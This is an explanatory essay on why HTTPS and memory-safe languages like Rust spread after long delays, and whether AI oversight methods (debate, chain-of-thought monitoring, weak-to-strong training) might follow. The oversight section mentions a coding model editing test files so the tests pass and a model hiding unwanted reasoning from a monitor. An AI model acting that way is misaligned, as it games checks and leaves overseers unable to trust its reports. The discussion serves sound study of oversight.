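# How web encryption and memory-safe languages came into use, and whether AI oversight could follow

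## What web encryption, memory safety and AI oversight are

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Netscape, which made an early browser, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, but for about twenty years most web pages were sent unencrypted. Memory-safe programming languages prevent many security flaws by default. They are older than the web, but the makers of operating systems and browsers wrote most of their code in C and C++, which lack that protection, and began to replace some of it only in recent years. In both cases, engineers knew of a protection that broadly worked, but most of the people who could have used it did not.

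AI oversight techniques are methods for checking what an AI system does or says, including work that people cannot easily judge unaided. Researchers have proposed many of them. The histories of web encryption and memory-safe languages may bear on whether AI developers will use these techniques routinely, and what would lead them to do so.

### What someone on the network can read or change

When a browser requests a page over plain HTTP, the request and the page travel as readable text through machines run by other people, such as a café's wifi router and those of the internet provider and the networks beyond it. Palmer and Zhu, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, divide attacks into passive and active ones. A passive attacker copies the traffic without changing it. Firesheep, a free tool that listened to other people's browsing on shared wifi, worked this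 way. It captured session cookies, which are short tokens that a site gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to type a password at every click. Anyone who copies the token can act as that user.

An active attacker alters the traffic or redirects it. Palmer and Zhu mention a prank, the Upside-Down-Ternet, which turned the pictures on a page upside down for people who borrowed somebody's wifi. The same operation can put malicious code or false information into the page. Partial encryption doesn't help much against this. Some sites used to encrypt only the data that a visitor submitted and not the page with the form on it. The web agency Lullabot's *Why Does HTTPS Matter?* points out that an attacker can edit the form in transit so that it sends the data to a different address.

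HTTPS prevents both kinds of attack. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists three protections: machines along the route cannot read the traffic, they cannot modify it, and the browser can verify that it has reached the intended site. The first two come from encrypting the traffic with a secret key that the browser and server agree on at the start of the connection, and from checking each piece of data for alterations.

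The last one needs something more. Suppose that the attacker in the café answers in place of the bank, agrees on a key with the browser, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real bank. Both connections are encrypted and the attacker reads everything in between. What stops this is the certificate, a signed file that ties a site's name to its cryptographic key. It works roughly like this:

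- The site's operator generates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one secret.
- The operator shows a certificate authority (CA) that it controls the site's name, for example by placing a file that the authority specifies on the site. A CA is an organisation that browsers trust to make this check.
- The CA signs a certificate that contains the name and the public key.
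- When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the signature against its built-in list of trusted CAs, and checks that the name and the expiry date are right.

The attacker in the café can copy the bank's public certificate but can't complete the last step without the private key. For years, operators did the middle steps by hand. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that opened to the public in 2015, introduced ACME, an open protocol that lets servers obtain and renew certificates automatically.

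Center for Internet Security's *White House Announces Federal Websites Must Move to HTTPS* notes that encryption leaves the addresses of the two computers visible, because the network needs them to deliver the data. Felt and colleagues note that an observer may also see the name of the site and the length of the messages, and can sometimes infer a little about the contents from these. The most basic kind of certificate shows only that somebody controls a name, so a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's name can get a valid certificate for it.

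### Twenty bytes in a ten-byte space

A memory-safety vulnerability is a security flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. HTTPS has no effect on these flaws because they are in the software at either end of the connection.

Think of a computer's memory as a long row of numbered bytes. A program written in C sets aside ten of them, numbers 100 to 109, for a user's name. In bytes 110 to 117 it keeps the address of the instruction to which it should return once it has dealt with the name. Now a user sends a name of twenty bytes. The copying routine puts the first byte at 100, the tenth at 109, and carries on: the eleventh goes to 110 and the twentieth to 119. Nothing in the language compares twenty with ten. Bytes 11 to 18 of the user's input have replaced the return address, so the program will jump to a place that a stranger picked. With careless input it crashes. With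 careful input the stranger may get to run code of their own. (Modern systems have defences that make this a good deal harder than it sounds, for example by shuffling where things sit in memory. They don't remove the error.)

That was a buffer overflow. A similar error can occur when a program reads memory. If it returns twenty bytes from a ten-byte space, it also reveals the next ten bytes in memory, which might be a password. Another common error is the use after free, in which a program gives up a piece of memory, new data is stored there, and the program then uses the old location as if nothing had changed. These errors still occur. Google fixed 247 vulnerabilities in version 155 of Chrome in October 2026, and all four that it rated critical were use-after-free errors, according to *谷歌 Chrome 155 浏览器更新内容汇总*, a summary of the release by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

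In a memory-safe language, the ten-byte space is stored with its length. Before writing an eleventh byte, the program compares the position with that length and stops with an error. In C, the same write might have given an attacker control. To prevent use after free, Java and Python keep a piece of memory until nothing in the program refers to it, which slows the program somewhat. The compiler for Rust, which Google now uses in parts of its Android phone system, rejects code that might use memory after giving it up.

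Most memory-safe languages let programmers switch off the checks in places or call older C code that lacks them, which is why the definition is limited to "most" such flaws and includes the phrase "by default". Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic errors, such as leaving out a password check.

### Three ways to oversee an AI system

A person can check an AI model's short calculation or one-paragraph translation. Checking a change to fifty thousand lines of code is much harder, and harder still if the model has more information about the code than the reviewer does.

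In debate, two models (or two copies of one model) argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Suppose the question is whether a large program contains a hidden back door. The judge cannot read the whole program, but if one debater points to a particular line and the other has to argue that it is harmless, the judge only needs to follow the dispute about that line. Developers can train the models by rewarding whichever one persuades the judge. The method assumes that a false claim is generally harder to defend against a capable opponent than a true one. If a clever debater can win while defending a false answer, the training will reward that too.

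Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Chain-of-thought monitoring checks that reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour, usually with another model. If a coding model writes that the tests are too hard and that it will edit the test file so that they pass, the monitor can flag or block the step before anyone accepts the work. This method is easy to set up and understand, but it is fragile because it depends on the written reasoning being related to what the model does. A developer who penalises a model for reasoning about unwanted behaviour may end up with a model that leaves such reasoning out of the text.

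The third technique is training a strong model under weaker supervision. The worry behind it is that people will one day have to train systems that are better than they are at the task in question, so that the answers they supply as examples will contain mistakes. Researchers can study a small version of the problem today. They let a small model label a set of questions, train a larger model on those imperfect labels, and see whether the larger one ends up better than its teacher. A natural score is the part of the gap that it recovers:

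$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the small model gets 60% of the questions right and the large model gets 90% right after training on correct labels, the gap between them is 30 points. If the large model gets 80% right after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 20 of those points, or two thirds. A result near zero would mean that the large model had merely learned the small model's mistakes.

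None of the three is as firm a protection as a length check on a ten-byte space, and that difference matters for any comparison. All of these protections have a safety cost, which is the money, speed, capability or staff time a developer gives up by using them. People in the field often call it the alignment tax. If a monitor costs a fifth as much to run as the model it watches, the computing bill goes up by a fifth. A debate needs several runs of a model where one would have produced an answer. HTTPS required buying and installing a certificate, and memory safety mainly requires learning a new language and rewriting code that already works.

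In each case, too, the party that pays for the protection gets only part of the benefit. A shop pays for its certificate, for example, but its customers benefit most because their passwords are safer. So a protection can be well worth having for everyone together and still not seem worthwhile to the party that has to pay for it.

### How HTTPS spread

Netscape introduced HTTPS in about 1994, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), and its main uses then were payments and logins. In 2014, The Intercept still called it "woefully under-used".

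The best continuous record of HTTPS use is Google's *Transparency Report*, which has drawn since early 2015 on data from Chrome users who share their usage statistics. It tracks the page-load share, the percentage of pages opened in a browser that arrive over HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has since levelled off. In between, Google announced in November 2016 that more than half of the pages on desktop Chrome came over HTTPS, and Aas and colleagues gave a range of 72–95% for 2019. Most of the change therefore took place in about five years, after twenty years of very little.

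The top of that range may be a little too high. OSnews' *Chrome* quotes a 2023 post in which the Chrome team wrote that a "stubborn 5-10%" of traffic was still on HTTP, which doesn't fit well with 95–99% three years earlier. The shape of the curve is not in doubt, though.

Thompson and colleagues found that private addresses, such as the 192.168.0.1 that many people use to configure a home router, are by far the largest source of the remaining plain HTTP. Millions of routers use that same address, so there is no single owner for a CA to check. Without private addresses, the HTTPS share rises from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux computers and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Thompson and colleagues also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic on public sites, and concluded that many of them could switch without much difficulty but had never given it attention. Certificates for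 public sites were already free by then, so price can't be the whole explanation.

In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public site over HTTP. In Google's early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no such warning in a given week (Help Net Security, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, 2026).

### Pages or sites

Page-load share is only one way to count, and Felt and colleagues show how far the answer can move with the method. All of these figures come from their measurements of February 2017:

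| What they counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Pages opened in Chrome on Windows, United States | 63% |
| The same, including moves within a page | 77% |
| Time spent looking at pages, same group | 76% |
| Pages opened in Chrome on Android, United States | 57% |
| Pages opened in Chrome on Windows, Japan | 36% |
| 100 top non-Google sites that use HTTPS by default | 44% |
| About a million sites that offer HTTPS at all | 40% |
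| The same million, HTTPS by default | 10% |

"By default" here means that the site redirects visitors from HTTP to HTTPS. (The paper gives the last figure as 17% in its discussion but 10% in its table of results.) So most desktop browsing was already encrypted while about half of the top sites and nine in ten of the wider million still defaulted to plain HTTP.

The main reason is that people spend much of their time on a few sites. Felt and colleagues conclude that a few elaborate sites, like Facebook and Gmail, account for a disproportionate part of desktop browsing, and those sites had mostly switched to encryption. On Android phones, many people use separate apps for such services, so small sites make up more of their browsing and the encrypted share is lower.

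Browsing habits also affect the percentage of page loads that use HTTPS. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search Google for cats and read the same nine results, all on HTTP sites. One opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten uses HTTPS. The other uses a single window and returns to Google after every result, so about 50% do. For this reason, they prefer to measure what users experience by time spent on pages, and what developers do by a scan of the million sites.

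The choice of measure matters for any argument about causes. A few dozen large companies can raise the share of page loads by themselves, and they have security teams for whom a certificate is a trivial expense. The share of sites rises only when a great many small operators act, or when somebody acts for them. Both shares rose, but on different schedules. Among the top 100 sites, 24 used HTTPS by default in February 2016 and 44 a year later, and Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* gives 71 by about October 2017. For the wider web, Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis*, counted 62,043 sites that redirected to HTTPS in August 2015, under 7% of those that responded. He counted 528,498 in March 2020 and 658,038 in June 2026, when they made up 80% of the sites that responded. HTTP Archive's *Security*, which uses a different sample and a looser test (whether the home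 page arrived over HTTPS), gives 97.3% on mobile in 2025, 17 points higher than Helme's 2026 figure. Both are defensible estimates of how much of the web uses HTTPS.

### Cost, shocks and gatekeepers

There are three main explanations of why such protections go unused for so long and then spread so fast. The first is that they are too expensive or difficult to adopt until somebody makes them cheap and easy enough. The second is that they spread after shocks, which are events or disclosures that sharply raise the perceived danger of going without them. The third is that most organisations adopt them when a gatekeeper leaves them little choice. Gatekeepers are parties whose defaults or rules many others must meet, such as browser makers, hosting companies or regulators.

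These explanations can all be partly true, and one can contribute to another. Thompson and colleagues write that Chrome could consider its stricter warnings only because HTTPS was already so common, so at least some of the pressure came after the growth it might seem to explain. But they imply different things for AI oversight. If cost was decisive, researchers who make monitoring or debate cheaper are doing most of what is needed, and developers will adopt these techniques. If shocks were decisive, routine use may have to wait for an incident that frightens the people who pay for it. If gatekeepers were decisive, developers might not use even a cheap technique against a well-known danger until someone with power over them required it.

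## The case for cost: free and automatic web certificates

The argument that cost held HTTPS back is mostly about certificates. Until Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, the owner of a small site who wanted HTTPS usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand, and do both again a year later. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated the work. Among sites that stayed popular throughout the period, the number without HTTPS fell by two thirds in a little over three years. If the cost explanation is right, most owners had no objection to HTTPS and adopted it once it no longer required money and hours of work.

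### What a certificate cost in 2015

Aas and colleagues collected list prices from mid-2015 for the five largest CAs that charged for certificates. A one-year certificate for a single name cost $69 at GoDaddy, $76 at Comodo, $149 at GeoTrust, $195 at DigiCert and $399 at Symantec, an average of $178. A wildcard certificate, which covers all the names directly under a domain (such as shop.example.org and mail.example.org), averaged $766. Four years later, all of these prices were the same or higher.

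Browsers treated the $69 certificate and the $399 one the same way. CAs added warranties and security scans to justify the price difference, and Symantec charged an extra $597 a year for a certificate with a more modern type of key. The market was confusing enough to support independent websites that only compared CAs.

Cheaper certificates did exist. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) gives a range of $5 to $1,000 a year. StartCom, a CA, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, though it charged to cancel one. So for four years before Let's Encrypt, hobbyists could have had HTTPS without paying, but few of them did. This counts against any version of the cost argument based on price alone.

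Certificates also took work to obtain and install. Operators had to use obscure commands, sometimes wait days for the CA, and then work out how to configure the server. Even when the CA issued the certificate at once, administrators in usability studies often needed more than an hour to install it. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

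About 20% of certificates also expired before anyone renewed them. In 2015, browsers showed customers an alarming warning when a site's certificate had expired, but opened plain HTTP pages with no warning. A shop that adopted HTTPS and then forgot to renew its certificate could therefore lose more business than one that had never adopted it.

People disagreed at the time about how much this mattered. In late 2014 the software developer Tim Bray wrote, on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, that he couldn't take seriously the idea that cost was a serious obstacle. Bowman (2014) replied that he did take it seriously. They may have had different sites in mind. A company with an IT department could easily spare $69 and an afternoon. But when Mirian, Thompson and colleagues signed up for hosting plans as ordinary customers for *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), the cheapest plan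 at the French company OVH cost €1.49 a month, or about €18 a year. A $69 certificate would have cost more than three times as much as a year of that hosting.

### Computing was already cheap

Encryption also takes computing power, which engineers once regarded as the main expense. In a 2008 discussion among network operators, the security researcher Steven Bellovin recalled a competent system designer who wanted HTTPS, but it would have made his whole system ten times as expensive. Sam (2008), who replied to Bellovin, already used special hardware for decryption.

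Two years later the problem had largely disappeared for ordinary sites. Adam Langley, who worked on encryption at Google, published the first figures for Gmail in ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a write-up of a conference talk. That January, Google had switched all Gmail users to HTTPS without adding any machines or special hardware. On the public-facing servers, encryption took less than 1% of the processor load, less than 10 KB of memory per connection and less than 2% of network overhead. Langley also reported that a single processor core could set up 1,500 new encrypted connections a second with the key size common at the time. At that rate, a site with 5,000 visits a day would need three or four seconds of processor time a day to set up one connection per visit.

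The delay for visitors was a better reason to hesitate. Opening an HTTPS connection took up to two extra round trips between browser and server before any of the page could arrive. Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of the "S" in HTTPS*, loaded each of the 500 most popular sites 20 times over HTTP and 20 over HTTPS. On a 3G mobile connection, HTTPS added more than half a second for about 90% of the sites, and at least 1.2 seconds for a quarter of them. On fibre, it added more than half a second for 40%. The researchers called the added delay "not negligible", which seems fair, since online shops worry about much smaller delays.

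Very large volumes of data were another exception. Watson (2014) of Netflix, discussing video delivery on a W3C list, argued that a new standard could not overcome the costs by itself, and asked for a timetable that was not "cost-prohibitive". Gmail's messages are tiny compared with video, so Langley's percentages don't apply to it.

Computing costs don't explain why a bakery or a local newspaper went without HTTPS until 2016, because the computing had been cheap for them for at least five years. The belief that it was expensive may have persisted, since Naylor and colleagues still described higher infrastructure costs as a common expectation in 2014. But when Let's Encrypt opened, it changed the price of the certificate and the work of maintaining it, not the cost of computing.

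### How ACME does the work

ACME divides the job between a program on the site's server, the client, and the CA's own software. To get a certificate for example.org, they go through these steps:

1. The client generates a pair of keys for an account and registers the public key with the CA. It signs its later messages with the private key, so there is no password for anyone to keep.
2. The client sends an order, which lists the names that the certificate should cover.
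3. The CA generates a random token and sends it to the client, along with a choice of tests.
4. In the usual test, the client puts a file containing the token at an agreed address on example.org and reports that it is ready. The CA fetches the file. Someone who doesn't control the site can't put the file there, and can't prepare it in advance because the token is new each time.
5. The client sends a signing request, which contains the names and the public key that the site will use for HTTPS.
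6. The CA signs the certificate and issues it, and the client installs it on the server.
7. Before the certificate expires, the client places another order. ACME has no separate procedure for renewal.

The process involves no person at either the CA or the website. Let's Encrypt's staff cannot issue a certificate by hand or make exceptions, which avoids a common source of mistakes at older CAs. In the 90 days to 22 September 2019, clients completed 266 million tests, and 86% used the file. Most of the others used an entry in DNS, the directory that translates site names into network addresses.

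Automatic checks have weaknesses. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one of Let's Encrypt's tests did not reliably prove control of a domain on many shared servers, which host several customers' sites. Let's Encrypt restricted that test at once and later dropped it. An attacker who can redirect network traffic close to the server or the CA may still be able to pass the other tests.

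Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, where other CAs had traditionally offered a year or more. That looks like a step backwards for a project that wanted to save people work, and the reason is that it makes doing the work by hand unattractive. Suppose that an operator forgets one renewal in five, in line with the old lapse rate. With yearly certificates, the chance of getting through a year without a lapse is 80%. With four renewals a year it is

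$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

so the operator will probably have an outage within the year, and has a good reason to install a client instead. Ninety days is still long enough for someone with unusual equipment to manage by hand. A short lifetime also limits the damage if a thief copies the private key, because browsers don't always check whether a CA has cancelled a certificate.

The automation seems to have worked. In January 2019, 2.2% of the top million sites that used Let's Encrypt had expired certificates, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites in the top million, even though the Let's Encrypt sites had to renew several times as often.

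Certificate lifetimes have kept getting shorter. In 2025, the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, added an option for short-lived certificates (ISRG, 2025). Other certificate authorities have to shorten theirs too, though not as much. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's rule-making body, adopted a schedule under which the maximum lifetime of any new certificate was to fall to 200 days in March 2026 and to 47 days in March 2029, which is so short that hardly anyone will want to renew certificates by hand.

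### Why free and automatic go together

Aas and colleagues think that Let's Encrypt succeeded because it was both free and automatic, and that each property depends on the other. Some earlier certificate authorities had a free tier and others had some automation, but none had combined the two.

A free CA needs automation because of the number of certificates it issues. In January 2019, Let's Encrypt had 91 million unexpired certificates, and replacing each of them every 90 days meant issuing more than 360 million a year. If an employee had spent one minute on each, the work would have taken about six million hours a year, which is full-time work for some 3,000 people, while ISRG had 13 full-time staff.

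Automation also depends on certificates being free, though this is less obvious. Software can request a paid certificate as easily as a free one, but somebody has to arrange the payment, and an expired credit card can make the next renewal fail. The problem is larger for a hosting company. If it owes a CA money for every site, it can't switch on HTTPS for all its customers without asking them.

"Free" here means that somebody else paid. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, two thirds of it on staff, and got 83% of its funding that year from corporate sponsors. In January 2019 its certificates covered 155 million names. Dividing one by the other gives

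$$\frac{\$3{,}000{,}000}{155{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.02$$

or about two cents per name for a year. The real figure is somewhat higher, because the $3.0 million leaves out donated services and because there were fewer names earlier in 2018. It is also a cost of production, while GoDaddy's $69 was a retail price that had to cover sales and support. Still, the gap is more than a thousandfold, and it suggests that most of what a site owner paid in 2015 had little to do with what it takes to check a name and sign a file.

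### A host with 100,000 sites

This expense and labor grow quickly for a company that runs websites for other people. A host with 100,000 customer sites, each with its own name, would pay $6.9 million a year for certificates at GoDaddy's $69, the lowest of the five list prices. Installing them at an hour each would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. If a fifth of the certificates then lapsed, visitors to 20,000 customers' sites would see a browser warning, and many of those customers would presumably call the host.

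Real hosts would have paid somewhat less, because CAs gave volume discounts and installation gets faster with practice. At $5 per certificate, the bottom of the range that Manousis and colleagues give, and six minutes of work per site, the total falls to $500,000 and five members of staff. A host might be able to afford that, but it would still be spending $5 plus labour every year on a customer who pays perhaps $20 and hasn't asked for HTTPS.

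With ACME, the host connects its systems to Let's Encrypt once. Suppose this takes two engineers three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus some maintenance afterwards. If the client renews every 60 days, the host obtains about 600,000 certificates a year, or about 1,650 a day, and pays nothing for them. Adding another 100,000 customers would hardly change the host's costs. At two cents a name, serving the first 100,000 customers costs ISRG about $2,000 a year.

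Hosts also set part of the price themselves. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, points out that hosts had a reason to keep HTTPS for their more expensive plans, since customers who needed it, such as shops, could pay more. A free certificate doesn't remove that incentive. Mirian and colleagues found that GoDaddy still charged its website hosting customers $75 for a certificate in April 2018. Among sites outside the 10,000 most popular, 23.8% of those on GoDaddy had working HTTPS in August 2017, compared with 80.6% of those on Cloudflare, which switched it on automatically and for free.

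That comparison may make the cost argument look stronger than it is. Customers choose their hosts, and people who care about security may avoid one that charges extra for it. OVH also offered free and automatic HTTPS but reached 49.2%, slightly below Digital Ocean (50.7%), where customers had to set everything up themselves. Digital Ocean rents out bare virtual machines, so its customers are probably more skilled.

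Mirian and colleagues also checked whether sites were more likely to have HTTPS if their server software worked with Certbot, a free ACME client that handles most of the installation for an individual operator. They found no relationship. It isn't a sharp test, because the two most common server programs both worked with Certbot, but it agrees with other evidence that small sites mostly got HTTPS from their hosts. In the winter of 2018–19, Certbot accounted for half of the network addresses that requested certificates from Let's Encrypt but only 11% of the names. A plugin for cPanel, a control panel that many hosts give their customers, accounted for nearly 49% of the names. (A host that switches on HTTPS for everyone is also exerting a form of pressure.)

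### Where 141,000 sites got their certificates

The best before-and-after evidence is a panel of about 141,000 sites that Aas and colleagues followed from 2015 to January 2019. They included only sites that were among the million most popular at every one of five checks, so the figures don't merely reflect new sites replacing old ones. The numbers of sites at three of the checks were:

| Source of certificate | Sept 2015 | Feb 2017 | Jan 2019 |
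|---|---|---|---|
| None (no HTTPS) | 62,142 | 48,511 | 20,362 |
| Let's Encrypt | 0 | 8,199 | 30,229 |
| Comodo | 17,624 | 26,411 | 32,059 |
| cPanel | not listed | 3,847 | 3,934 |
| Amazon | not listed | 1,112 | 3,787 |
| DigiCert, GeoTrust, Thawte and Symantec | 25,367 | 25,051 | 21,372 |
| GlobalSign | 6,888 | 4,683 | 5,766 |
| Others | 29,468 | 23,676 | 23,978 |

The table combines DigiCert with three other brands because in 2017 DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business, which included them. Nearly all of the DigiCert brand's growth, from 4,669 sites to 20,811, came from sites that had used the other three.

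The number of sites without HTTPS fell by 41,780, while the number using Let's Encrypt rose from zero to 30,229. Comodo, cPanel and Amazon also made clear gains. cPanel included free certificates with its control panel, and Amazon gave them free to customers of most of its hosting services. Let's Encrypt, cPanel and Amazon, which all charged nothing for a certificate, together had nearly 38,000 of these sites by 2019, while the older paid brands, apart from Comodo, shrank or stayed about the same size.

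Comodo's gain of 14,435 is harder to interpret because it sold certificates and also supplied other companies that gave them away. Cloudflare was probably the most important of these. Mirian and colleagues found that 9.4% of less popular sites were on Cloudflare in 2017, and that 80.6% of those had working HTTPS. If the same shares held in the panel, about 10,700 of its sites had HTTPS through Cloudflare. If Comodo signed most of those sites' certificates, as seems likely, they could account for a large part of its growth. Some may have been in place by 2015, so 10,700 is closer to an upper limit on their contribution to that growth than a best guess.

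It's tempting to conclude that free certificates brought in nearly all of the 41,780, but the table only gives totals. A site that dropped a paid certificate for a free one adds to Let's Encrypt's row without adding to the number of encrypted sites, and Aas and colleagues report that this was common. Of the long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, 75% had previously had HTTPS through another CA. (They base this on 94,000 sites, three times as many as the 30,229 in the panel, although they describe the two groups in almost the same way. The percentage therefore deserves some caution.)

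If 75% is right for the panel, only about 7,600 of its Let's Encrypt sites were new to HTTPS. Adding every site that used cPanel or Amazon, and the generous estimate of 10,700 for Cloudflare, brings the total to about 26,000. The remaining sites, nearly 16,000 or more than a third of the drop, apparently got HTTPS some other way, and many probably paid for it. The true figure could be higher or lower if some sites changed supplier more than once. Still, it looks as though many established sites could afford a certificate all along and bought one in these years for some reason other than cost.

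### Popular sites and the rest

The figures for traffic are even less favourable to Let's Encrypt. It had more valid certificates than all other CAs combined, but in early 2019 they accounted for only 3.6% of full handshakes, the exchanges that open an HTTPS connection, among users of Firefox Beta, the test version of the browser. None of the 100 most popular sites used a Let's Encrypt certificate until July 2019, when Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, began to.

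Large sites had also started to move well before 2015. Naylor and colleagues followed the traffic of about 25,000 households in Europe and found that the share of web connections using HTTPS more than doubled between April 2012 and September 2014, to 44.3%. The share jumped in April 2013, when Facebook switched all its users. YouTube began to send video over HTTPS in January 2014. The $399 price of a certificate had not been holding either company back. Cheap certificates therefore explain little about why most *pages* came to arrive over HTTPS.

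The reply is that Let's Encrypt opened HTTPS to small sites, which is a different achievement and the one its founders intended. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2017) examined all the certificates that Let's Encrypt issued in its first year, to September 2016. These certificates covered 4.3 million domains, 98% of them outside the million most popular. Three companies accounted for 47%: Automattic (22%), which runs WordPress.com, OVH (19%) and the shop platform Shopify (6%). From January 2016, more than 90% of the use by hosting companies was on shared servers, the cheapest kind of hosting, where margins are thin and paid certificates had made the least sense.

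Most of these sites seem to have been new to HTTPS. Manousis and colleagues report that J.C. Jones, a Mozilla engineer, estimated that 90.4% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates had not had a web certificate before. This is compatible with the 75% above, which covers only sites that had been popular for years. However, Jones had designed Let's Encrypt's infrastructure. He may also have counted some existing HTTPS users as new, because his main source was a set of public logs in which many older CAs did not yet record their certificates.

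Some domains that obtained a certificate also weren't using it. When Manousis and colleagues connected to the domains in early 2016, only about half answered with a valid Let's Encrypt certificate. Aertsen and colleagues found 63% somewhat later and regard that as a minimum. Some owners may have tried the free certificates and then forgotten them. Even if we exclude a large share of sites for these reasons, millions of small sites gained HTTPS within a year or so of its becoming free and automatic, and it's hard to think of another reason why WordPress.com's bloggers would have gained it all at once.

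Let's Encrypt has since become the usual choice. ISRG's annual report (2025) counts over seven billion certificates in ten years, and in late September 2025 Let's Encrypt issued more than ten million in one day for the first time. The number of sites is more informative, because Let's Encrypt's certificates expire quickly and each renewal adds to the certificate count. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, gives a figure of more than 700 million sites, while ISRG's anniversary review from the same year says the number is "closing in on" a billion. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) cites the tracker W3Techs, which finds Let's Encrypt on about 68% of the sites whose CA it can identify. ISRG now attributes its growth to the growth of the web itself, as one would expect once most sites that lacked HTTPS have it.

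Another obstacle for small sites disappeared at about the same time, which makes the effect of price harder to isolate. On shared hosting, many sites use one network address, so the server needs the site's name before it can present the right certificate. Browsers solved this by sending the name in the first message of the handshake, an extension called Server Name Indication. Internet Explorer on Windows XP never supported it, so those visitors would have seen certificate errors on any host that relied on the extension. The usual alternative was a separate network address for every site. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014, and Aertsen put XP's share of use at close to 0.5% by late 2016. Free certificates would have been much less useful to the cheapest hosts a few years earlier.

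## The case for cost: memory-safe code that is cheaper to maintain

Let's Encrypt made an existing protection cheap. Memory-safe languages, by contrast, had been free to download for decades, but programs written in them ran more slowly, and companies would have had to rewrite millions of lines of C and C++. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, offers memory safety at about the speed of C. Google now reports that its Android developers also spend less time reviewing and undoing changes in Rust than in C++. If other companies find the same, memory safety saves developers time once a team has switched, and the main obstacle is the effort of switching, which AI systems have started to reduce.

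### Why Ada and Java did not replace C

The US Department of Defense commissioned Ada in the 1970s for software in aircraft, weapons and similar systems. An Ada program normally makes the length check that would have stopped the twenty-byte name. But Ada programmers who need to free memory usually do so by hand, so a use after free is still possible. Early Ada compilers were expensive, while C came with the Unix operating system and spread with it. Ada remained in use in aviation and defence but was rarely used in ordinary operating systems or browsers.

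Java, which Sun Microsystems released in 1995, prevents both kinds of error. It relies on a garbage collector, the part of a running program that reclaims memory once nothing refers to it. This takes processor time and extra memory, and traditional collectors also paused the program at moments that were hard to predict. A browser that draws 60 frames a second has about 17 milliseconds for each, so a 50-millisecond pause makes it miss three frames. Collectors have improved a lot since then, but there is a more basic problem with using Java to write an operating system. The kernel, the core of an operating system, allocates memory to all other programs, while Java's runtime needs an operating system already running underneath it. Android therefore uses languages with and without garbage collectors. In *Rust in Android*, a post for Google, Vander Stoep (2025) describes Java and Kotlin as complementary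 to C, C++ and Rust rather than interchangeable with them.

Rewriting existing code was the other large expense. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a newer language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. Its maintainer, Jarred Sumner, estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a small team would need a year to rewrite it, with no new features or security fixes in the meantime. Browsers and operating systems are many times larger. Their engineers had also spent careers learning C++, and a company that chose another language would have had to retrain them or hire others.

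Companies mostly tried to make C and C++ safer. They patched vulnerabilities as people reported them, added defences that make flaws harder to exploit, and built tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) acknowledged that tools and guidance were not preventing memory-safety vulnerabilities, which had made up almost the same proportion of its catalogued flaws for over a decade. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, still thinks memory safety depends on the skill of programmers, according to the French article *Microsoft élève Rust au rang de langage de premier plan*. His view is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figures unless its programmers were less skilled than most.

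### Ownership and borrowing

A garbage collector finds out while the program runs which memory is still in use. Rust's compiler works it out beforehand, from rules that every program has to follow:

- Each value has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the memory automatically.
- Assigning a value such as a piece of text to another variable, or passing it to a function, moves the ownership. The compiler rejects any later use of the old variable.
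- Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but no reference may outlast the value.
- At any moment a value can have many references that only read it, or a single one that can change it, but not both.

Here is a program that breaks the rules:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
let label = &name;      // label borrows name
drop(name);             // frees the memory
println!("{label}");    // would read freed memory
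```

The equivalent C program compiles, and its last line prints whatever now occupies that memory. Rust's compiler rejects the program above because the third line gives up `name` while `label` still refers to it. Swapping the last two lines fixes the error. The compiler makes this check before the program runs, so it adds nothing to the running time. Rust does check array positions while the program runs, but these checks take little time and the compiler can often remove them.

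The rule about readers and writers prevents real flaws. Suppose one part of a program holds a reference to an entry in a table while another part adds entries. When the table outgrows its space, the program copies it to a larger one and frees the original, so the reference now points at freed memory. Sumner lists a flaw of this kind among those his team fixed in Bun before the rewrite. In Rust, the reference counts as a reader of the table, so no code can add entries while the reference is still in use.

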